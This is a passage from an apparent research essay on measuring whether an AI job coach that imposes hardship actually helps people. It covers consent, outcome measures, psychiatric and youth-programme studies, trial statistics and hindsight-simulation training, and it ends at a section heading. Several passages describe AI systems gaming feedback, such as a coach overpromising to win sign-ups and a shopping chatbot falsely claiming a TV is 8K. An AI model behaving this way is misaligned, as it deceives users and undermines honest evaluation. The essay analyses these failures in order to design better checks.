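Later research casts doubt on the approval itself. In England, researchers identified 1,570 involuntary patients at 22 hospitals and interviewed about a quarter of them (396) a year later. Of those interviewed, 40% thought their admission had been justified, but nobody knows what the patients who weren't interviewed would have said. Patients who were unhappy with their treatment in the first week were less likely to call the admission justified a year later, and more likely to be back in hospital against their will. This counts against the idea that people get over their early complaints.

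A study in 11 European countries asked 1,613 patients, three months after admission, whether admitting them had been right. The share who said yes ranged from 46% to 86% across countries, and the countries still differed after the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. Whether patients later approve therefore seems to depend heavily on where and how hospitals admit them, so a single figure for the share who come to agree would mean little.

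In longer interviews, several English patients with mixed feelings accepted that they had needed treatment and that hospital had prevented harm. But they thought that care at home or a shorter, voluntary stay might have worked as well. A light arm is meant to settle that question, which other patients' approval cannot answer.

The analogy with growth is weak in several ways. Many of these patients were too ill at admission to judge their own situation and had clearer minds when they judged it later, whereas Ruth is as capable of judging in week 1 as in week 12. The hospitals were trying to treat an illness and prevent harm, and the researchers asked whether the admission was needed or right, not whether it made anyone grow. Gardner's interviewers were not on the clinical staff, while the job coach asks about its own work. The analogy does hold in one respect, since people can accept the result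 of a hardship and still object to having had it forced on them.

### Asking people while they are well

Psychiatry has also tried asking for consent first, through self-binding directives. In these documents, someone with a recurring mental illness consents, while well, to involuntary treatment in a future crisis, even if she refuses it at the time. They are also called Ulysses contracts, after the hero who had his crew tie him to the mast before they sailed past the Sirens.

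In a British survey of 932 people with bipolar disorder, 719 (77%) thought self-binding directives were a good idea. *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021) analysed the reasons 565 of them gave. Of the 463 supporters in this group, 411 said their thinking becomes distorted when they are ill, while 26 of the 65 opponents said their thinking during an episode was still valid. The support is strong, but only 5.6% of the people contacted completed the survey, counting carers, and the question began by mentioning that some people think the directives are a good idea.

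The Netherlands has had a law on self-binding directives since 2008, yet very few people have written one. In *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues (2023) interviewed seven patients who had a directive, 13 professionals and a policy expert. Most valued the control it gave patients, as one would expect from people who had chosen to use it. They also said that plans can fail when a crisis develops too fast or takes a form nobody foresaw, and one patient found it hard to tell ordinary excitement from the start of a manic episode.

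There is stronger evidence for a milder kind of planning. *Effect of Psychiatric Advance Directives Facilitated by Peer Workers on Compulsory Admission* (2022) reports a French randomized trial of 394 adults with schizophrenia, bipolar I disorder or schizoaffective disorder who had previously been hospitalized against their will. *Psychiatric advance directives for people living with schizophrenia*, the trial's protocol, explains that one group could write down a crisis plan and their wishes with help from a trained peer support worker. They could also name someone to speak for them. This group had significantly fewer compulsory admissions than the group without that help. The trial can't separate the effect of the document from that of the peer worker's company, and it did not test whether binding people against a later refusal benefits them.

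A self-binding directive would let Ruth tell the coach in advance to ignore her if she wants to quit in week 3. The case for such a directive depends on the person losing the ability to make the decision. Being discouraged is not the same as losing that ability, and a coach that could treat it as such would have a reason to judge people incapable too often. A gentler version is reasonable. One person van Melle and colleagues interviewed explained that a directive can work simply by reminding patients what they wanted, so that they accept treatment voluntarily. Ruth could write herself a note in week 0 about why she signed up. If she asks to stop, the software shows her the note once and then lets her stop.

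### What a proper request for consent contains

Dutch law provides a useful starting point. According to Scholten, Efkemann and colleagues (2023), in *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, a comparison of three countries, a Dutch directive must describe the circumstances that call for treatment, the treatment itself, its maximum duration and the conditions for ending it. An independent physician has to confirm that the patient is able to decide. A job programme doesn't need a physician, but its description should be just as specific. Anderson and colleagues likewise want plain descriptions of each mode that explain when the model will challenge the user. For people who join the job programme after the first trial, the description might run as follows, with invented figures:

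> For twelve weeks you will send about 25 applications a week, and most employers will not reply. Twice a week the coach will interview you and criticize your answers bluntly. It will hold back hints in the exercises. Near the end it will tell you which setbacks it judges were good for you. Of every 100 people who started this version, 20 quit, and 30 saw less of their friends. People began with an average of 4.0 out of 10 in an unaided practice interview and scored 6.0 a year later. People in a version half as hard scored 5.9.

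Many readers of that paragraph would choose the easier version, which is a good reason to make the company print it. These results won't exist yet for the first thousand participants, so the company should tell them it does not know whether the extra difficulty helps. Those participants should agree to either arm before the lottery. If they decided only after learning their arm, people who dreaded the hard arm would leave it, and the two groups would no longer be alike.

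Someone whose pay does not depend on enrolment should write the forecast, using the records of everyone who started, including those who quit. The coach should not write or present it. Scholten and colleagues suggest involving a trusted person or a neutral party, such as a peer support worker, in drafting a directive, because relatives and professionals may put pressure on the patient. A former participant could fill this role in the job programme.

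A person may agree to almost anything the day after she loses her job. A week between reading the forecast and signing would give her time to talk it over, and the coach should not contact her during that week. The length of the wait should depend on what is at stake, so a tutor that holds back an answer for ten minutes needs no waiting period.

Anderson and colleagues ask for a right to overrule the coach. That right means little unless Ruth can stop without giving a reason, using a control that the coach does not operate. She should also be able to move to the lighter version, because if quitting means losing all help with her CV, she may put up with the rest to keep that help. The company should still measure how she is doing a year later.

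Consent to 25 applications a week does not cover 40. The company should compare the current load with the figure in Ruth's signed consent, because a coach that adds two applications every week can go far above that figure without a large change in any one week. The company should also ask for consent again before a new kind of hardship, a new goal or a major software update. Retraining may make the coach harsher even if its name and description stay the same.

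This kind of consent covers only the hardship that the company controls. Ruth never agreed to lose her job. If the coach later tells her that losing it was good for her, she has agreed, at most, to hear the coach's opinion.

### When the system shapes what people expect

A coach that can change how people remember a hardship can also change what they expect from one. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that labels, defaults and framing can steer people even when they opt in. For example, "coach mode" sounds more appealing than "the version in which one person in five gives up". If the company rewards the software for sign-ups, the consent rate becomes a proxy that the software can exploit, and it may learn to promise too much. It could also make the easier version sound bleak, for instance by suggesting that people who choose it rarely find work.

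Forecasts have one advantage over memories because somebody can check them later. The company can keep each forecast and compare it with what happened to the people who read it. If the company forecast that 20 in 100 would quit and 35 did, the forecast was wrong, and the next applicants should get a corrected one. But an outsider has to do the counting, because a company that grades its own forecasts could choose easy things to predict.

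A small experiment could show how much the programme's presentation affects consent. Half the applicants would read a plain forecast by an outsider, and half would hear about the programme from the coach. If 30% of the first group and 60% of the second chose the hard version, the coach's presentation would account for about half of the second group's consent. Asking applicants to explain in their own words what they are about to do, and to say how many people quit, would also show whether they understood it.

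### Experiences that nobody can judge in advance

Even an accurate forecast of a hardship may not be enough for informed consent. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that some experiences are transformative, meaning that you can't know what they are like until you have had them. Harman (2015), in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, restates the argument for the decision to have a child. Someone who has never been a parent supposedly can't know what it is like, just as someone who has never seen colour can't know what seeing red is like. She therefore can't know how valuable being a parent would be for her, so she can't decide rationally by imagining it. If this is right, a person who has never been through a long and painful course of therapy may be unable to give well-informed consent to one, however well somebody describes it.

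Harman thinks the argument underestimates how much people can know beforehand. Before she had a child, she learned a great deal about parenthood from having a much younger sister and watching a close friend with a baby. More importantly, a person can learn that an experience is valuable without being able to imagine it. If everyone who opens a mysterious box reports something wonderful and seems to live a fuller life afterward, it is rational to open the box.

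But the reports must be reliable, and Harman's earlier argument shows why some may not be. Parents may say that having children improved their lives when all they know is that they love their children. Harman advises asking for their reasons. An answer that weighs what the person gained and lost, and what her life might otherwise have been, deserves more trust than one based only on attachment. Anyone collecting former participants' accounts for a forecast should therefore ask what they gained and lost, not whether they are glad. The interviewer should also talk to people who had no contact with the coach near the end, when it was explaining everyone's setbacks.

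Paul's problem is fairly small for a job programme, because most adults know what rejection feels like, but it is larger for AI counselling about grief or trauma. One remedy is to ask for consent in stages, beginning with a short trial of perhaps two weeks, after which the person decides again. She will not yet know what the tenth week is like, but she will know more than she could have learned from reading beforehand. The forecast should include a statement of what she still cannot know, and her protection against that uncertainty has to depend more on the right to stop.

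### Who is being paternalistic

Asking for consent first is also the best answer to the charge of paternalism. Laukkonen and colleagues distinguish consented guidance from technocratic imposition by whether the user or somebody else sets the goals. They warn about systems with hidden beliefs about the good life that push users toward a few approved values. They also accept that some people will want a system that just follows instructions.

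On this view, the coach is guiding Ruth if she wants a post in accounts and has accepted the workload as a way to get one. It is imposing on her if it decides she needs resilience and arranges extra failures to build it. Vague permission makes guiding hard to distinguish from imposing, because the coach could justify nearly anything if Ruth signs up to "become stronger". This is another reason for her to name a specific goal and accept a specific load.

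Some influence remains even then, because somebody has to design the options and decide which appears first. Anderson and colleagues admit this and want those choices audited too. People who enrol in a college course or gym programme face the same kind of influence, and few would call it imposition if those enrolling could read the terms and leave.

Outcome checks test what the company claims about its coach. A critic might call them paternalistic, since an outsider's measurements could contradict Ruth's own view of her year, but they don't give anyone the right to overrule her choices. Suppose she reads that the hard version leads to a score of 6.0 and the easier one to 5.9, and picks the hard one because she enjoys a challenge. The company should let her, because refusing would be paternalistic, but it can't use her choice as evidence that the hard version works.

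Everyone who joins the programme signs before it starts, so their signatures can't show how it affected them. A year later, some will interview much better, some will be where they started and a few will be worse off. If the forecast was honest and Ruth was free to leave, her signature shows that the company had her permission to put her through those twelve weeks. To find out whether she grew, somebody has to measure what she can do afterward.

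## Choosing outcomes that show what people can do and how they live

The company can measure Ruth's progress in five ways. It can ask how satisfied she is, ask about symptoms such as anxiety, observe what she does, test what she can do without help, or check official records. The first two depend on Ruth's own reports, which the coach can easily influence. The other three are harder to influence by talking, but they cost more and miss things that matter to her.

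| Measure | What it covers | What it costs | How a system could improve it without growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction scale | Whether people liked the programme and think it helped | Almost nothing | Flatter people, or give the hardship an appealing explanation |
| Symptom scale | Recent anxiety, low mood or stress | A few minutes per person | Comfort people shortly before they answer |
| Observed behaviour | What people do, such as applying for jobs or seeing friends | Tracking, and some loss of privacy | Push people to do whatever the company counts |
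| Unaided performance | What people can do alone, as in a practice interview | An examiner's time | Drill the questions likely to come up |
| Official records | Jobs, pay, convictions, hospital stays, deaths | Permission, fees and a long wait | Steer people into any job that counts |

### The Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study

A crime-prevention experiment from the 1930s is a good test of whether people's later opinion of a programme matches what happened to them. Its founder, the Harvard physician Richard Clarke Cabot, believed that a steady adult friend could keep boys from poor neighbourhoods out of trouble. Welsh, Zane and colleagues (2022), in *Cohort Profile*, describe how his staff recruited boys aged 5 to 13 in Cambridge and Somerville, Massachusetts. Teachers considered some of them difficult and a similar number average. Psychologists rated each boy on 142 characteristics, such as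 his health, his aggressiveness and the discipline in his home, and used the ratings to form 325 pairs of similar boys. A coin toss decided which boy in each pair got a counsellor. Wartime shortages later forced the study to drop 72 pairs, leaving 253 pairs (506 boys).

The counselling lasted about five and a half years on average. Counsellors visited twice a month, tutored the boys in reading and arithmetic, took them on trips, encouraged them to go to summer camp and advised their parents. The other boys received nothing from the study.

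The first results were disappointing. Among all 325 original pairs, 96 of the counselled boys and 92 of the others had appeared in court by 1948, three years after the programme ended. Among the 253 remaining pairs, courts had convicted 107 of the counselled men and 95 of the others of a serious crime by 1956. Neither difference was statistically significant.

Joan McCord, who had worked on the 1956 follow-up, traced the men again between 1975 and 1979, when most were in their forties. About two-thirds of those who answered her questions about the programme said it had helped them (McCord, 1990). But McCord (1978) found in *A Thirty-Year Follow-up of Treatment Effects* that the counselled men had done worse than the other group in several ways. They were more likely to show signs of alcoholism or mental illness, to have a stress-related illness such as heart trouble, to work in less prestigious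 jobs, and to have died before 35. Among men with at least one conviction, the counselled men were more likely to have a second. Northeastern University, which now runs the study, reports that the counselled men did not do better on any outcome.

McCord later found some support for the idea that summer camps were to blame because they gave troublesome boys a lot of unsupervised time to learn from one another. But the counsellors chose which boys went and may have sent those already heading for trouble.

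The evidence that the programme did harm is weaker than the evidence that it failed to help. McCord's first analysis did not compare the men within their pairs, although a later one did. The result on repeat crimes covers only men with a conviction, and the original coin toss can't guarantee that the convicted men in the two groups were alike. A critic cited by Welsh and colleagues found that the boys without counsellors had started out slightly better off on 19 of 20 characteristics. And when researchers test many outcomes, a few may look bad by chance.

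The finding on early deaths has not held up. *Association of a Crime Prevention Program for Boys With Mortality* (Welsh, Zane and colleagues, 2019) used death records up to 2017, by which time 446 of the 506 men had died. The researchers could trace both men in 235 pairs. In 15 of those pairs only the counselled man had died before 40, and in 13 only the other man had. That makes the risk of early death 1.15 times as high for counselled men, with a 95% interval from 0.55 to 2.43, so the data fit anything from about half the risk to more than double. The groups did not differ significantly in how long they lived or in whether they died of natural causes. This follow-up covered only deaths, so it did not test McCord's findings on crime, drinking and work.

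Even setting aside the findings of harm, three rounds of records showed no sign of the help that most of the men reported. The men may still have been right that it was good to have an adult who took an interest in them. But the programme was meant to improve how their lives turned out, and their opinion of it was a poor guide to that. Cabot's programme provides evidence about hindsight approval, which nobody had trained the counsellors to win. Because the programme was kind, it provides no evidence about hardship.

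The men were also more likely than the comparison group to say that their work was unsatisfying. This was also a self-report, but it agreed with the records. The difference is that the question was about their lives, and McCord could compare their answers with those of men who had had no counsellor. The company can likewise ask people in both arms how they like their jobs and how often they see their friends, without mentioning the coach.

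### Asking people how they feel

AI companies often use satisfaction scores because they can collect them after every conversation, but the scores depend partly on things that have little to do with the quality of the help. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people whether they would rather talk about an emotional experience with a human or an AI, then randomly assigned them to talk with one or the other for five minutes. People rated the AI's support above a human's only if they had chosen the AI. If the same holds for difficulty, people who choose the hard version of the job programme may rate it more highly simply because they chose it.

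*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger trial of AI advice, with a representative sample of 2,302 people in Britain. Each participant talked with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most received advice about their health, career or relationships from one of eight versions of the chatbot, while a comparison group chatted about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those given personal advice said they had followed it, and 59.5% of the hobby group said they had followed something the chatbot suggested.

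The advice changed what people said they did, but it did not leave them better off than the hobby group. The researchers combined ten questionnaires on mood, symptoms and well-being into a single score. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal problem scored 0.09 lower than the hobby group. By the follow-up, the gap was 0.02, with a 95% interval from 0.07 lower to 0.04 higher. Both groups had talked to an AI, so the trial can't show whether talking to one helps. A single conversation may also be too little to change anyone's life.

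Two further results show why a company needs a comparison group. On a five-point scale of whether the advice made them feel better, people who said they had followed it rated it about one point higher than people who had not. The gap was just as large among people who had talked about their hobbies, but without that comparison a company could easily present it as proof that its advice works. About 6 to 8% of participants got noticeably worse on short scales for depression or anxiety and crossed the threshold for a possible disorder. The rate was much the same in every group, so these people would probably have got worse anyway.

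A single conversation can't show what happens with regular use. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), 2,028 British adults talked to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted one language model's internal activity to make five versions, ranging from cold and formal to warm and eager to befriend the user. They randomly assigned people to a version, and to either emotional topics or British politics.

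The warmer versions improved people's mood right after a conversation by about 2.5 percentage points on the mood scale, but this benefit shrank over the month. By the end, they made no detectable difference to emotional health, a combined score for depression, anxiety and general well-being (estimated effect 0, 95% interval ±0.05 standard deviations). Loneliness and social connection did not detectably improve either. People who discussed emotional topics during the month ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations.

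So a developer who rewarded the model for people's mood after each conversation would have favoured the warmer versions, even though users would have been no better off a month later. Symptom scales completed weeks later are a better check than mood on the day. But they don't distinguish growth from recovery, and a person can become more capable without feeling calmer.

For some scales, it isn't even obvious which end is better. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) draws on a randomized trial by Soh and colleagues in which students and online participants spent four days reflecting on their careers, either with an AI or in a journal. Those who talked to the AI ended up less committed to their career plans. Some may have realized they were on the wrong path, while others may just have lost confidence. Before the job programme uses a scale like this, someone has to decide whether a higher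 or lower score is better.

### A trial with a different aim

The Flourish trial had the most favourable results of these studies. Flourish is a mobile app whose chatbot, Sunnie, talks with users about their day and suggests activities such as keeping a journal, complimenting a friend or going for a mindful walk. It is meant to support people's well-being before they get into difficulty. It does not impose hardship or judge whether hardship was worthwhile, so the trial does not test what the job coach does.

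*AI for Proactive Mental Health* (Cachia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 486 students at three American colleges to six weeks with the app or to a waiting list. Compared with the waiting list, students with the app reported more positive feelings, less loneliness, a stronger sense of belonging and more resilience. Their scores for mindfulness and flourishing held steady while the other group's declined. The researchers found no significant effect on depression, anxiety, stress, negative feelings or students' confidence in their academic ability.

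Cachia and Zhao work for the company that makes Flourish and sit on its board. A third author, Julian De Freitas, advises the company and owns shares in it. The other three authors, who ran recruitment and data collection, declared no conflicts of interest. The team also registered its hypotheses in advance, published its data and reported the outcomes that did not improve, which makes the results more credible.

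The larger problem is the comparison with a waiting list. Students on the list had nothing new to do and no reason to expect improvement, and Cachia and colleagues accept that expectations or simply taking part could explain some of the gains. Conway and Ross's study-skills course also used a waiting list, and its students reported improvement that did not appear in their grades. Students in Flourish learn about mindfulness and then rate how mindful they are, so some may have learned to describe themselves differently. Cachia and colleagues suggest that later studies look at grades and whether students stay enrolled. A chatbot can't improve these functional outcomes just by changing how students describe themselves.

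### Observing what people do

What people do can differ from how they feel about their lives. In a three-week experiment for *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to an affirming, neutral or challenging AI, or to no AI. Those with an AI had twelve conversations about personal matters. The researchers chose topics on which agreement could do damage, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

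The challenging AI questioned people's views and offered counterarguments. The researchers prompted this by starting the conversation with a hidden exchange in which a user asks the model to point out contradictions and flaws in their reasoning. Of all the conditions in these trials, this one comes closest to the job coach's hard arm, though the AI argued with people rather than giving them more to do.

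Users of the affirming AI felt better understood and found the conversations more helpful than users of the other two AIs did. But they were less satisfied with their interactions with other people, scoring 5.51 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. There was no detectable difference in the time they spent with others. A company would have missed the effect if it had counted only hours with friends, and might have wrongly concluded that users were withdrawing from their friends if it had measured only satisfaction. Participants also reported their time with others themselves, which is weaker evidence than someone else's observation.

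The trial can't settle whether being challenged is good for people, because every planned comparison was between the affirming group and one of the other groups. It does suggest that a challenging coach would be less popular than an affirming one. In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three styles, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the affirming AI. Yet in the three-week study, the affirming AI did no more for people's emotional well-being than the neutral or challenging one.

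Researchers can also set up a situation in which people must give something up, such as time, to act. Such actions are harder to fake than answers, but researchers still have to interpret them. At the end of the trial by Kirk and colleagues, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to their AI, and 44% did. Those who said goodbye also reported more sadness about conversations ending, so the choice probably reflects some attachment. But people with the coldest version of the AI also said goodbye fairly often, and 15.8% of them felt worse afterwards.

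In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked with an AI about their relationships on five consecutive days, then listed unusual uses for a household object with an AI that suggested some impossible ones. The researchers led participants to think that part of their bonus depended on plausible answers, and counted how many impossible suggestions they accepted. The company could adapt this by giving people a draft application letter that contains a serious mistake. Anyone who has learned to judge an application should catch it, whatever they think of the coach.

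Following people's behaviour in daily life is more difficult. *When LLMs Can't Help* (2025) describes a seven-week randomized trial of a nutrition chatbot that tracked what people ate through MyFitnessPal, a food-logging app. The researchers paid participants in weekly vouchers to stay in the trial, and the chatbot lost access to the food logs for a time. Food logs also leave out whatever users forget or are unwilling to enter.

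Job applications are easier to count, but a coach can increase the count by urging people to send the same letter to every employer. The company should therefore treat sending 25 applications a week as part of the hardship, not as evidence of growth. Otherwise, the hard arm will score higher because the coach told its participants to send more.

### Testing people without help and using official records

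An unaided practice interview comes closer to the skill the programme is supposed to teach. Ruth answers an examiner's questions without the coach, because people can do well with an AI's help and still learn little. Studies of learning with AI have examined this problem. The examiner should write new questions each time, because if the coach has access to them beforehand, it can drill people on good answers. Ruth's score will then go up even if she can't handle a question she has never heard.

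The main drawback of practice interviews is how much of the examiner's time they take. Two half-hour interviews for each of 1,000 people, one before the programme and one a year after it, would take 1,000 hours. Choosing 200 people at random from each arm would cut that to 400 hours but give a less precise answer. A practice interview also covers only part of Ruth's life.

Official records can cover people who don't answer questionnaires. In the 1970s follow-up of the Cambridge-Somerville study, researchers found records for 494 of the 506 men, but only 343 completed an interview or questionnaire. Records are also kept by someone with no stake in the programme, such as an employer's payroll clerk. But they are crude, because a conviction depends partly on what the police notice, and a payroll entry doesn't show whether Ruth can stand her job. Both Ruth and whoever holds the records have to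 give permission to use them, and a job that starts in March may not appear until the summer.

Being on a payroll is still a good main outcome for a job-search programme, because people joined to find work. The company should also measure pay and hours, to show whether people are just taking the first available job. It can add the practice interview, a few questions about friends and job satisfaction, and the goal that each person named at the start. A coach could still improve one of these without helping anyone grow, but improving all of them that way would be harder.

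The company should name its main outcome before the results come in. Suppose the extra difficulty does nothing, and the company tests five unrelated outcomes, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm. The chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. A company that could choose its main outcome afterwards would often find an apparent benefit to report.

### What the employment figures can and cannot show

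Suppose that a year after the job programme, 250 of the 500 people in the hard arm (50%) and 255 of the 500 in the light arm (51%) are in work. The difference is minus 1 percentage point. For simplicity, this assumes the company can trace everyone, including people who quit.

Five jobs out of 1,000 people could easily be luck. To see how much luck might matter, the company can calculate the standard error, which is the typical size of the chance variation in the difference:

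√(0.50 × 0.50 / 500 + 0.51 × 0.49 / 500) ≈ 0.032

The standard error is 3.2 percentage points. A 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors to each side of the result, so it runs from about minus 7 to plus 5 points. If the company repeated the trial many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true effect.

The result does not support the claim that the extra difficulty helped people find work. It also doesn't establish that the difficulty was useless or harmful, because a gain of 4 percentage points or a loss of 6 would fit the data. A large benefit is unlikely, so the company would have to withdraw any promise that the hard version would get an extra 10 people in every 100 into work.

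At 25 applications a week, people in the hard arm each sent about 150 more over the twelve weeks than people in the light arm, or about 75,000 more in total. The company chose to ask for this extra work, so it should have to show that the work achieved something. Until it can, the coach has no basis for telling Ruth that she needed thirty rejections to find a job.

A larger trial could give a clearer answer. With 500 people in each arm, the company would have only about a one in three chance of detecting a true 5-point effect. The usual target is an 80% chance. With employment near 50%, the number of people needed in each arm is roughly

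n ≈ 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.05² ≈ 1,570

The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5%, the 0.84 sets the chance of detecting a real effect at 80%, and the 0.05 in the denominator is the 5-point effect. Because the effect is squared, detecting one half as large takes four times as many people, so a 2.5-point difference would take nearly 6,300 in each arm.

The practice interview provides more information from the same thousand people because it gives each person a score rather than a yes or no. In the earlier figures, the hard arm averaged 6.0 a year later and the light arm 5.9. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, the 95% interval for that difference runs from about −0.15 to +0.35, so the extra difficulty is unlikely to have added much more than a third of a point on a ten-point scale. That is a fairly precise estimate of the effect on interviewing, but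 the company still needs the employment figures to know whether people found work.

The company would need just over three rounds of 1,000 people to reach 1,570 in each arm. It could combine the rounds only if the coach stayed the same. If it retrained the coach after each round, as it does now, the combined figure would be an average over several versions of the coach, and the version now talking to users might be better or worse than any of them.

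## When to measure, and how to handle people who drop out

The employment figures are based on the assumptions that a year was the right time to measure and that the company could trace all 1,000 people. If either assumption is wrong, the result may be misleading even if the measure itself is good.

### What waiting removes and what it leaves

In week 12, Ruth may be relieved that the programme is over and grateful for the attention, and she may have just been told what she learned from her setbacks. Such feelings fade. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, the mood benefit of warmer AI companions faded within a month. Waiting to measure also gives people in the comparison group time to catch up.

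The timing of a measurement can greatly change how large a benefit appears. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (Menzel, Schimpf and Bohné, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 254 adults to one conversation with a chatbot that reinterprets painful events, or to questionnaires alone. In about 20 minutes, the chatbot picks out a belief that keeps the person unhappy, such as never being good enough, questions it, and asks what now feels different. A week later, distress had fallen by 9.2 points in the chatbot group and 3.7 in the other. After about five weeks, it had fallen by 9.8 and 7.3 points. The difference between the groups had shrunk from 5.5 points to about 2.6, mostly because the other group was recovering without the chatbot. Earlier relief is worth having, but a company that measured only at one week would have overstated the lasting benefit.

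Time also lets people find out whether what they were told was true. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension that asks users to rate an AI's answer immediately, and again when an email suggests that they have acted on it. Over two weeks, eight people gave both ratings for 71 conversations, on average 44 hours apart. They changed their trust rating for 40 of the conversations, lowering it for 32. One participant had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy based on ChatGPT's answer, then learned that the policy no longer applied. Eight people are too few to show how common this is, and the researchers can't rule out hindsight bias, the tendency to feel afterwards that one knew all along.

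Waiting helps much less once someone has settled on a story about what happened. If Ruth spends the spring telling friends that the rejections toughened her, she may remember the year that way by December. Later answers can also still depend on circumstances. Three months after compulsory admission, for example, patients' approval of it varied between countries. And if Ruth still has the coach on her phone, she is as exposed to its influence in week 52 as in week 12. The company should end access to the coach in both arms on the same date, or at least record who kept talking to it and stop it from discussing the programme in the month before a follow-up.

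### Choosing the dates in advance

When to measure depends on how long the outcome takes to appear. An examiner could test Ruth's interviewing in week 13, but only a later test can show whether she kept the skill. Finding work takes months, and payroll records arrive even later. Measuring at six months and one year would suit the job programme, with the one-year measurement as the main one.

The company should count follow-up time from the day of the lottery, because people who quit have no finish date. Gebreegziabher's method of waiting for an event works for rating a travel tip, but if the company waited for people like Ruth to find a job before following up, it would never reach those who didn't find one.

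Fixing the dates beforehand stops the company from picking a flattering one. Suppose the hard arm, having sent twice as many applications, is 6 percentage points ahead in employment at three months, level at six, and 1 point behind at a year. A company that could choose its date afterward would advertise the three-month figure. That figure is still worth publishing, since three months' wages matter to someone who is unemployed, but it is evidence of finding work faster and only weak evidence of a lasting gain. Some benefits may take more than a year to appear, so the company can plan a two-year follow-up, provided it doesn't keep postponing its conclusion until the results are favorable.

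### Hindsight simulation

A year is a long wait for a company that retrains its models often. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a shortcut called reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. Another model simulates what would happen after the advice is given, and the evaluator sees that outcome before giving feedback. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way to train on raters' preferences, raters judge the advice before anything has come of it. They have to guess the consequences, and the model can influence their guess.

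The difference is easiest to see in symbols. Let s be the facts after the conversation, such as what each television on sale can do. Let z be the user's state of mind, θ her preferences, and EU the total benefit she can expect from then on. Then

foresight value = E[EU(s, z; θ)], with s drawn from b(z)

hindsight value = E[EU(s, z; θ)], with s drawn from P

where E means an average, b(z) is what the user believes about the facts after the conversation, and P is what the simulator predicts. If the chatbot exaggerates a television's features, b(z) changes and the foresight value rises. P stays the same, provided that the simulator never sees the conversation, so the chatbot gains nothing by exaggerating. This holds even if the simulator is often wrong, because its mistakes don't depend on what the chatbot told the user.

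Liang and colleagues also prove that looking further ahead reduces the error. Suppose the evaluator sees N steps into the future, each step counts γ times as much as the one before, and R is the gap between the best and worst reward for a single step. Then the estimated difference in benefit between two systems is wrong by at most

γ^(N+1) × R / (1 − γ)

With γ at 0.9 and R at 1, the limit is about 1.1 after 20 steps and 0.05 after 50.

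They tested the method on chatbots that advise people on purchases, restaurants and online courses. The user chooses among three options, each with a price and eight features. The chatbot can see the features, but the user has to ask about them. She has one firm requirement and may choose nothing. Her "true utility" is 0 if she chooses nothing and −1 if her choice fails the requirement. Otherwise, it is the lowest price among suitable options divided by the price she paid. In one case, the user required a television with 8K resolution. Two of the three had it, at $1,438 and $1,860. Buying the cheaper one scores 1, and buying the more expensive one scores 0.77. The chatbot trained on immediate feedback recommended the third, which cost $1,010 and had no listed resolution, and told her it was 8K.

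A large language model simulated the users during training. In the shopping task, immediate feedback raised satisfaction to 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while true utility fell to −0.71. With hindsight, satisfaction reached only 0.41, but true utility rose to 0.18. Immediate feedback also raised satisfaction and lowered true utility in the restaurant and course tasks, where hindsight again raised true utility. In the shopping task, true utility still reached 0.12 when the small model being trained was also the simulator.

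Liang and colleagues then had 200 people use one of two shopping chatbots. Participants rated the chatbot, learned whether the item they had chosen met their requirement, and rated the chatbot again. Buyers could then keep the item or return it, and a return counted as regret.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
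| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings did not reveal the difference. The tasks took five minutes and the purchases were imaginary, so the figures are of little use for judging how people feel after spending their own money, but they show that a rating can miss a large difference in what people ended up with.

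The method can miss a better option that the person never learns about, which matters for coaching. In another case, the buyer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $950 and $770, but the chatbot trained with hindsight presented the $950 model as the only suitable one. The buyer got the racks she wanted, so learning the outcome gave her no reason to complain. Liang and colleagues also tried "oracle hindsight", which gives the evaluator full information. Ruth can't have full information about her own life, because she went through only one version of the programme.

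### Whether the method transfers to coaching

A television either has 8K resolution or it doesn't, and the buyer wants the same thing before and after the purchase. In Liang's formulas, θ never changes, but in Kanwal and Tran's model of endorsement, the person's preferences change, and the system helps to change them. A shopping chatbot would also get good ratings in hindsight if it could convince buyers that resolution never mattered. That would be hard to do, but the job coach can tell someone who is still unemployed that resilience was the real goal.

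The simulator would also need much more information, because Ruth, unlike a television, is supposed to change in response to what the coach says. Predicting how she will be in a year requires knowing whether thirty rejections make people like her more capable or only more tired, which is the question the company is trying to answer. If the simulator was trained on stories in which suffering improves people, it may predict growth whatever the coach does.

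Hindsight simulation could still make the coach more honest about facts, such as which employers are hiring or how many applications usually lead to an interview, and help the company discard bad versions early. But to test the claim about growth, the company needs real outcomes and a fixed standard, such as the goal Ruth wrote down in January.

### Why drop-out favours a harmful system

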